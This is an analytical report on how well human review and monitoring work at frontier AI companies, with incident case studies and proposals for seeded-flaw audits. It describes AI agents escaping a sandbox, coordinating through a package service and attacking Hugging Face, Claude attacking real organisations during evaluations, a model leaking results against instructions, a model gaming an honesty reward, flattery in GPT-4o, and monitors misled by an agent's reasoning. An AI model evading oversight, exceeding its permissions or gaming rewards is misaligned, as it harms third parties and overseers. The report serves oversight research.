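Pistillo and colleagues reported in November 2026 that nobody had run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The 70% in the worked example is invented because no developer has published a real figure. Apollo tests monitors for AI companies, so it has some interest in regulators asking for more tests, but the companies'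 own statements support its finding.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for executives who approve major decisions. AI agents would submit some deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how many of them people overrode. For example, an agent might recommend internal deployment based on a test report for the wrong checkpoint. The test would have to include sound proposals too, because an executive who rejected everything would score 100%.

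A company that makes ten major release decisions a year makes too few to hide 30 flawed ones among them. It would have to run most of these tests as exercises in which the executives know roughly what is going on, so the results would show how well they do when they are paying attention. Blind tests would work better for more frequent approvals, such as exceptions to an agent's permissions.

### How Anthropic measured agents' influence on experts

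The closest experiment that Pistillo and colleagues cite is the Anthropic trial behind the 86% figure. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the full results.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked with the coding agent Claude Code. They had to estimate how well an advisory programme worked for a fictional farming cooperative and then recommend what to do with it. This involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

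For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know about the assignment. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, participants who ignored the agent would have matched its choice about half the time, whatever their own preferences. They matched it 86% of the time. One way to read this result is to suppose that the agent determines some share *d* of decisions and people make the rest on their own. Then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, so *d* is 72%. The researchers report the same effect, with participants 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

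Some participants had taken a side before the agent made its case. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax.

The participants' own accounts would not have revealed this influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an AI company asked its head of safety whether an agent had influenced her decision, she could sincerely but wrongly say no.

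The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of the others. In the main analysis, the estimated effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the p-value falls to 0.037 without adjustment for participants' characteristics, and that both p-values are one-sided. This is weak evidence of a direct effect, but the agent could affect the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

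A separate group of 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes rather than 65, and 6 of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who had an agent. The groups aren't comparable, because the analysts chose whether to use an agent and those without one had less experience on average. Still, it would be unfair to cite the 86% without mentioning that the analysts who used the agent made fewer serious errors.

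The study is also limited to one task, one profession and one model, and the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than usual. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The most important limit for oversight is that both options were always defensible, so a participant who followed the agent made no mistake. The result is strong evidence that agents can steer experts where there is no right answer, but it doesn't show how often experts would approve something wrong, which a test with flawed proposals would measure.

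However, many safety decisions are of the first kind. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to count a crashed test run as a failure or leave it out, and the choice might decide whether a model looks dangerous. If the same agent advises every team, the teams may all make the same choice and mistake this for independent agreement.

The researchers' suggestions include having the agent argue for both options and asking the expert for an opinion first. Participants who had already taken a side often switched, so asking first won't be enough. But if the software saves the first answer, someone can later see what changed after the agent spoke.

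### Wrong advice from AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Unlike the Anthropic trial, most experiments on it use advice that is plainly wrong, so they are closer to a seeded-flaw test.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

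Experience doesn't always help reviewers catch faults. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are a small group. A plausible explanation is that they relaxed when the software marked nothing. A good engineer could relax in the same way after seeing that the AI monitor gave a code change a low risk score.

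According to TecnoAndroid, a larger set of five experiments was published in July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. They asked 3,132 people difficult questions and always let them answer "I don't know". Some participants also saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, which made them much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect, so bonuses or warnings probably wouldn't solve the problem inside a company.

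A safety reviewer has an advantage over these participants if she can open the transcript and check the AI's summary against it. A company could measure how much that helps by putting a false statement in a summary, then giving some reviewers only the summary and others the transcript as well. The experiment would be inexpensive, and its result would apply directly to the reviewers' job.

### Time to review and fix

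A reviewer who finds every fault a week late may prevent little harm. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, time-to-review-and-patch. It adds up the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to an adequate fix.

They illustrate it with OpenAI's September 2026 training incident, in which the flag took up to 15 minutes and human review began three minutes later. OpenAI's account says the run "was killed 2.5 hours later". If those 2.5 hours started when the review did, the episode lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, nearly 90% of it after human review began.

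So the delay in this case came after the problem had been detected and had someone's attention. Business Today mentions as an advantage that the team could investigate during the run. Investigators may well learn more from watching a live run than from reading its logs, but the model keeps running while they watch. The run ended long after the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for clearing a serious alert. The published times don't show whether staff cut the model off from the internet before then, which would be much less worrying than leaving it connected throughout. A useful report would give the time of each of these actions.

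Anthropic staff almost always review flagged transcripts within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is fast enough to discover a recurring problem in a model's behavior, but far too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage now. Monitors that can block actions are meant to do that.

Average times can also mislead, because they leave out faults that nobody catches. A monitor that flags easy faults at once but misses every difficult one will have an excellent average. Seeded flaws avoid this problem, since the company knows when it planted each one. It could report, for instance, that people had found and fixed 55% of the seeded flaws within an hour and 63% within a week, and never found the other 37%.

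Reviewers also slow down when they have too much to do. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's current rate. At that pace, the backlog would take about 100 weeks to clear.

This is probably too pessimistic, because people review 50 transcripts a week now but could review more. At ten minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take about 830 hours, so 21 people could read them all in a week if the company pulled them off other work. Many of the flags would also have the same cause. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one. Their doubt is reasonable if the agents keep working in the meantime, because thousands of agents can do a lot in a week.

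Delays can grow well before a backlog looks alarming, so a team that seems to be coping may be only a few extra flags a week away from long waits. In the simplest model of a queue, where flags arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from a flag to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If a team can handle 50 flags a week and receives 40, the average is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. At 45 flags it is a full day, and at 49 it is a week.

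People under that kind of pressure will probably read faster and miss more. A company could measure this on an ordinary workday by replaying the flags from an old incident, with some seeded flaws among them, and counting how many of those flaws its reviewers catch by the end of the day. If management responds to the backlog by letting AI agents close flags on their own, the delay will shrink even though people aren't reviewing any faster. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the flags that AI agents close separately.

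## What have known failures shown about the reviews that were assumed?

Real incidents are less controlled than seeded-flaw tests, which use invented faults, but they show which reviews people relied on and what happened to those reviews when something went wrong. Most accounts of these incidents come from the companies involved.

### Reviews that people skipped

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's new models before the public used them. That year Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. In 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in the test. It later conceded that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not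 reviewed the test beforehand.

Microsoft could evidently give users the model without the board's consent, so the approval step could not by itself prevent deployment. It is unclear whether the board would have stopped the test. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to prevent a wider release once it learned what had happened. Neither company seems to have published the board's rules or explained what it changed afterwards, so this account relies on press reports and Microsoft's belated confirmation.

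xAI's chatbot Grok provides a clearer example. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI announced the next day that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt (its standing instructions) without authorisation and had circumvented the company's code review. Any reviewer who read the new instruction would probably have questioned it, so skipping the review made a real difference.

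xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. It could have added the block earlier. In February 2025 one of its founders had explained another embarrassing prompt change by saying that an employee made it without asking anyone.

Anthropic disclosed much smaller lapses when it updated its policy in October 2024. In the policy's first year, the company completed one set of evaluations three days late and was unclear about where staff should note changes to its placeholder evaluations. It also ran some tests without standard techniques that might have improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded by making the policy more flexible and improving how it tracks compliance.

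The third lapse deserves the most attention. A late evaluation is easy to spot, but a test that draws out too little of a model's capability can finish on time, satisfy the procedure and still make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic found these problems by reviewing its own compliance, so the list includes only what its staff looked for and chose to publish.

### Warnings that people overruled

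In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after completing the release.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had carried out several reviews. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

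The testers had noticed a symptom of the fault, but their opinion was only advisory. The evidence that outweighed it was a poor test of the model's behaviour, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good, and would explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch.

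That is a sensible change, though testers presumably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine. If every doubt blocked a release, OpenAI would release very little or testers would learn to keep quiet. A doubt could instead trigger a specific test before launch. A few hours of checking whether the new GPT-4o praised bad ideas might have resolved the testers' doubts.

People also overrule automated warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and graders it uses to train models. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company's systems could vet them, and a person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month from April, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and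 reinstated those only after staff had fixed them.

In some cases, reviewers dismissed genuine flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is the series arrangement from the earlier worked example. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't published how often reviewers made this mistake, so the case confirms that the problem exists, but the human catch rate is still unknown.

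### An internet connection that nobody checked

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations while it was supposed to be attacking fictional ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first account. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built them. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

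Everyone had assumed that the machines were isolated. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company has named a person or team responsible for testing the connection. The Platform and Security teams in the earlier mapping example had the same problem, except that here the handoff was between two companies. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises to agree on each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers and to document them.

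When Irregular's engineers invent a company for an exercise, they normally check that no real company or website has the same name. In this case they checked but missed a little-known domain, and Claude attacked it. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run, since somebody may register a matching domain after the first check.

Irregular traces "the issue" to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of the three incidents. Irregular may be using "the issue" to mean only the domain-name case, which it says affected several of its customers.

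Monitoring, the second safeguard, was limited. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concedes that it relied largely on the configuration of the environment. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, which involve thousands of simulations. It reports that models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the actions a model is supposed to take in a hacking test.

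Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude attacked a real target. Staff who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But simply trying to reach the internet from the test machine would have revealed the open connection before the first run.

No routine review uncovered the problem. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found all three cases by the next day. The evidence had been in the transcripts since April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

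Even then, the search was incomplete, because the AI agents it relied on missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, had Claude review the 9.2 million it picked out, and found nothing else as severe.

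Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that it wasn't in a simulation and had acted recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

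When Anthropic replayed the incidents through its new monitoring, the AI monitors that read transcripts afterwards made much the same mistake. They missed the most worrying case because Claude's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake, though they caught the others. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Carlucci and colleagues had suggested that a reviewer who starts with an agent's explanation may fail to question its premise, and the missed case is a documented example, though with an AI reviewer.

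Anthropic now wants every cyber evaluation to run without internet access by default, and asks its partners to verify this before each one. The prompt should state which systems are in scope, and a monitor should end the exercise and alert a person if the model acts outside that scope. The company has adopted the same practices internally.

Anthropic found other settings that people had wrongly assumed were correct. It had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, a practice OpenAI's guidelines also warn against. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations and have added technical safeguards. A person could have read every task in those runs without noticing the fault, because it was in how the training software used the results.

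### Alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had tested the isolation of its sandbox before its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the test couldn't cover security flaws nobody knew about, and the agents found some in an internal service that supplied their software packages. After that, safety depended on whether people noticed what the agents were doing and reacted.

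People noticed several times, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
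- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed known weaknesses.
- On 7 July, the evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, another alert led responders to the agents. On 20 July OpenAI connected them to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public, and began to contain them.

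OpenAI took 23 days to get from the June alert to containment, and about eight weeks from the first sighting in May.

The June and July decisions went wrong for different reasons. In June, the responders had found the message board but let the evaluation continue. In STPA terms, they had at least some of the right information and still acted unsafely. In July, more authority would not have helped the leaders in charge of the response, because they didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it.

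The July responders also reviewed the wrong problem. They worked out how the package service had failed and repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board, but they needed to ask why agents in separate tests were cooperating to get around their restrictions. OpenAI observes that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why a security team treated the incident as a damaged server.

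The decision in June is easier to understand than it looks in hindsight. A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and the people on call apparently had no precise rule for when to stop one. Stopping the evaluation might not have prevented the attack, because the model that did most of the damage had been in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet.

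OpenAI's AI monitors might have made up for the missed signals, but nobody had turned them on for these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the incident occurred. Anthropic also concluded that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Both companies watched agents more closely at work than during tests. This is an odd priority, since developers often switch off a model's safeguards for a test, but it makes some sense if everyone thinks of evaluations as safety checks and not as activities that need checking themselves.

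Someone could also have checked whether the tasks in the hacking evaluation were solvable. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Solving every task by hand would take a lot of work, but a reviewer could have listed the ones no model had ever solved to see where agents were most likely to resort to drastic measures. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution.

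OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, and introduced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts. It is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Under these rules, the June responders would have had to show that the alert was harmless instead of deciding that it wasn't serious enough.

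Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have". METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concerns what the agents did. The account of what employees saw and decided comes mainly from OpenAI, and advisers it hired validated the key findings.

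### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The tests had therefore covered the right problem, and the company acted on the result.

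The case contrasts with GPT-4o, where OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts. It is less clear that a written rule made the difference. The main risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't obviously include a model that exceeds its instructions, so the decision may have depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time. OpenAI had also just been through a very public failure, and a company may be more careful in the months after an incident than it is years later.

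The pause in work on the original Astra, described earlier, is better documented. OpenAI announced it on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The pause seems to have ended when OpenAI met its conditions rather than on a preset date, although OpenAI had set those conditions itself. OpenAI then added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, a much earlier stage than public release.

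Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during training, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many caveats to score well on a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. An average score would probably not have revealed this behavior, so the case is modest evidence that reading a model's output can catch problems in time to correct them.

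### The failures compared

Several cases appear more than once in the table because more than one review failed in each. Anthropic's late evaluation in 2024 is by far the mildest entry.

| Type of failure | Case | What went wrong | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review specified | Anthropic's cyber evaluations, 2026 | Nobody clearly had the job of confirming that the test machines were offline | Anthropic and Irregular |
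| | OpenAI's hacking evaluations, 2026 | AI monitors did not cover them | OpenAI |
| Review skipped | Microsoft's test in India, 2022 | The joint safety board did not review it beforehand | Kokotajlo; Microsoft, after a denial |
| | Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Somebody bypassed code review | xAI |
| Review performed on the wrong thing | GPT-4o, April 2025 | The tests measured whether users liked the model, not whether it flattered them | OpenAI |
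| | OpenAI's response of 5–7 July 2026 | Responders repaired a server but did not investigate why agents were cooperating | OpenAI |
| Warning overruled | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good test results outweighed the testers' doubts | OpenAI |
| | Alert of 27 June 2026 | Staff on call let the evaluation continue | OpenAI |
| | Anthropic's training environments, 2026 | Reviewers dismissed genuine flags | Anthropic |
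| Response too slow | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and containment | OpenAI |
| | Anthropic's cyber evaluations, 2026 | The earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months | Anthropic |
| | Anthropic's policy, 2023–24 | Staff finished one set of evaluations three days late | Anthropic |

Only the skipped reviews would be easy to find in a log. Conformance checking could catch a Bing test run without approval or a prompt change made without code review, if the log recorded the test or the change. The GPT-4o release would have passed this check, because the tests, the user trial, the expert testing and the decision all took place in order. To find that failure, an auditor would have had to read the testers' comments and ask why they did not change the decision.

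Missing reviews are even harder to find. Nobody had required a connection test for Anthropic's evaluations, so no log would contain a failed one. Finding that gap beforehand would have required a process map.

### Culture and rules

David Robinson thinks AI companies can't solve these problems with rules alone. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he wrote or supervised many of the documents people now use to judge OpenAI. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which thezvi quotes at length.

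Robinson argues that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and pay attention to culture. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error doesn't lead to disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make more capable models behave well when people aren't looking, and that companies need to find out before building them.

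According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, the former employee objects in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from what happens. He thinks this practice leads the company to fix problems only after they appear.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agreed and said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience, but objects to shipping products with known flaws when this teaches them nothing new. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the practice had been a great success. He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to continue, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment too. His argument is fair for GPT-4o, where users quickly exposed a fault and OpenAI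 withdrew the update, but much weaker for Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in the experiment.

Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, said that the core of Robinson's criticism is correct and that practices suited to the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. thezvi agrees that rules don't restrain a company determined to get around them, but insists that laws also matter. He also thinks the culture Robinson describes would not be enough for AI systems far more capable than people.

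The known failures partly support Robinson. Nobody writing a procedure could have anticipated a message board run by agents, so it mattered whether the team that saw it in May found it alarming and whether anyone would listen. It isn't public whether they tried to tell the people in charge. Culture also affects how people follow a rule. The Canadian nurses, for example, ticked boxes for discussions that never took place.

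Several of the failures had simple remedies that required no change of culture. xAI needed software that blocked unreviewed changes, and Anthropic needed someone to test a network connection. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows how a company can write caution into a procedure. An engineer who is unsure at three in the morning no longer needs the courage to stop an expensive run, because the rule calls for stopping it.

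Robinson's comparison with other industries also provides evidence both for and against Robinson's argument. Airlines and nuclear plants have strong safety cultures, but they also have a great many written rules, and inspectors who check that they are followed. Even so, somebody at Boeing failed to record that a door plug had been opened. Culture is also much harder for an outsider to check than a rule, and a company can sincerely believe that its culture is good until someone reads its transcripts and finds otherwise.

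### What the disclosed cases leave out

People outside the companies cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they don't know how many reviews worked. Code review at xAI may have stopped hundreds of bad changes before somebody bypassed it. If OpenAI's on-call staff had correctly let 500 similar evaluations continue that spring, their decision in June was a rare error by a fairly reliable team, but the same error would suggest a much less reliable team if they had handled only five such alerts.

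Successful reviews seldom become news, because there is nothing to report when a reviewer quietly sends a model back for another week of work. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to release it and a newspaper found out that the company had changed its mind.

Many failures probably stay hidden too. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who argued that even the Hugging Face attack seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the Californian, New York or Illinois laws. In another case, an unreleased OpenAI model posted its test results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI stopped using the model internally until it had improved the safeguards, but apparently didn't tell the public for at least ten weeks.

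Disclosure also depends on whether a company looks for incidents. Anthropic found its first three because OpenAI's announcement prompted a search, and the fourth because METR needed transcripts. Without those two events, it might still believe that its test machines had been offline. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts and can report four incidents. A company that has never searched can truthfully say it knows of none, so the companies that search hardest and publish most will appear to have the worst record.

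## What can people outside the company verify?

A company that searches its own records decides what to look for and what to publish. Outsiders can check its claims in four ways, each suited to a different question. Suppose a company says its head of safety read the transcripts of a hacking test before employees started using a new model.

- Scoring the company's published policy shows whether she was supposed to read them.
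- Testing the model shows how good it is at hacking.
- Reviewing the company's risk report shows whether the evidence in it supports the decision to use the model.
- Auditing the procedure shows whether she read them.

An outside test of hacking ability can't show whether anyone at the company read the model's transcripts, because a model that can't hack will pass either way. Outsiders have done a fair amount of scoring, testing and reviewing, but very little auditing.

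### Scores for published policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frontier safety policies of all twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

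The largest gap was in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The best existing practices together scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Companies could probably improve these scores fairly quickly, because other industries have already worked out what these jobs involve.

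The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. Siméon Campos co-wrote the ratings and is the lead author of the framework that the benchmark is based on, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from how he recommends. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, which lets a company dispute them. They also acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. Anthropic's 34% is the score for a policy that it replaced two months later.

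A newer and broader rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), also ranks Anthropic first overall. OpenAI leads in risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

Ratings and laws can give companies conflicting incentives. A precise promise earns a higher score but is easier to break, and California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. A rating is most useful for finding decisions that a policy assigns to no one.

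### Tests of models

Outside testers can find faults that a company's own staff missed. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that the testers found. The testers first thought an attacker couldn't exploit either one, but when they combined both with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

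The testers showed that the attack worked, which is strong evidence about the product but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's reviewers. The reviewers may have looked carefully and missed a difficult flaw, or they may not have looked at all.

Testers also depend on what the company gives them. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, access to the model's raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI points out that a test result depends on the software around the model, which controls how the model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Testers therefore need to know whether that software matches what employees or customers will use.

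METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

### Reviews of a company's evidence

Some claims are too expensive for outsiders to test. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outside assessors to criticise the method and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the assessors' comments led to changes in the training process, and that the company published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. These disclosures make the review easier to trace than most, though OpenAI still chose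 what to show the assessors.

Outsiders can also review a company's risk report, as METR did with one of Anthropic's in October 2026. If a report says that people read 50 flagged transcripts a week, the reviewer can question whether 50 is enough, but would need the records of the review queue to check that people read them.

METR also assessed how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems are probably contributing. An outside estimate is valuable because Anthropic's own figures rely partly on Claude's ratings of its own work. The estimate also matters for human review, because if models improve twice as fast and Anthropic still publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, each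 report has to cover twice as much change.

### Attempts to check what people did

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders more access to a company than a model test does. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

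Investigating the employees' decisions rather than the agents' behaviour would have required different evidence, such as the on-call team's messages from June. Six days would also have been a short time for that investigation.

Outsiders without access can only compare a company's promises with public events. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) did this for the commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general when it restructured. The group lists the kinds of decisions employees made before and after the attack, such as whether to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume its evaluation. Public documents can show that those decisions turned out badly, but they seldom show who made them or what that person had read.

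### Internal audit

Many large companies have a team of internal auditors, employees or contractors who check whether the company's controls work. They report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could set up such a team.

Unlike the four outside checks, internal audit is done by people who work for the company and report their findings to the board, so outsiders may never see the results. By design, the auditors have unrestricted access to the company's information all year round. They don't work for the managers whose decisions they check, which distinguishes internal audit from a safety team's own review. A chief audit executive proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan.

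Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Auditors can examine the model itself (for example, whether its dangerous-capability tests are valid), the systems around it (such as logging and access controls), or governance (including release gates and the power to override them). They consider model audits the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, and governance audits the cheapest and longest-lasting, because decision rights rarely change.

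That last point looks doubtful for AI companies. Anthropic revised its policy repeatedly in 2026, and some of the revisions changed who had to approve a risk report or who could review it. The low cost also applies to only part of the auditor's job. An auditor with no technical training can find out whether the head of safety opened a report, but needs help to judge whether average scores could have revealed the crashed test machines.

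A company could hire its own auditors, outsource the work, or combine an internal chief audit executive with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination because the internal staff can handle the most sensitive material while the specialists add expertise and credibility. They also discuss annual, quarterly and continuous audits. By their figures, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three or four releases, the earliest nearly a year old.

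But the board has to want the answers. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett's warning that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

### The four firms working inside OpenAI

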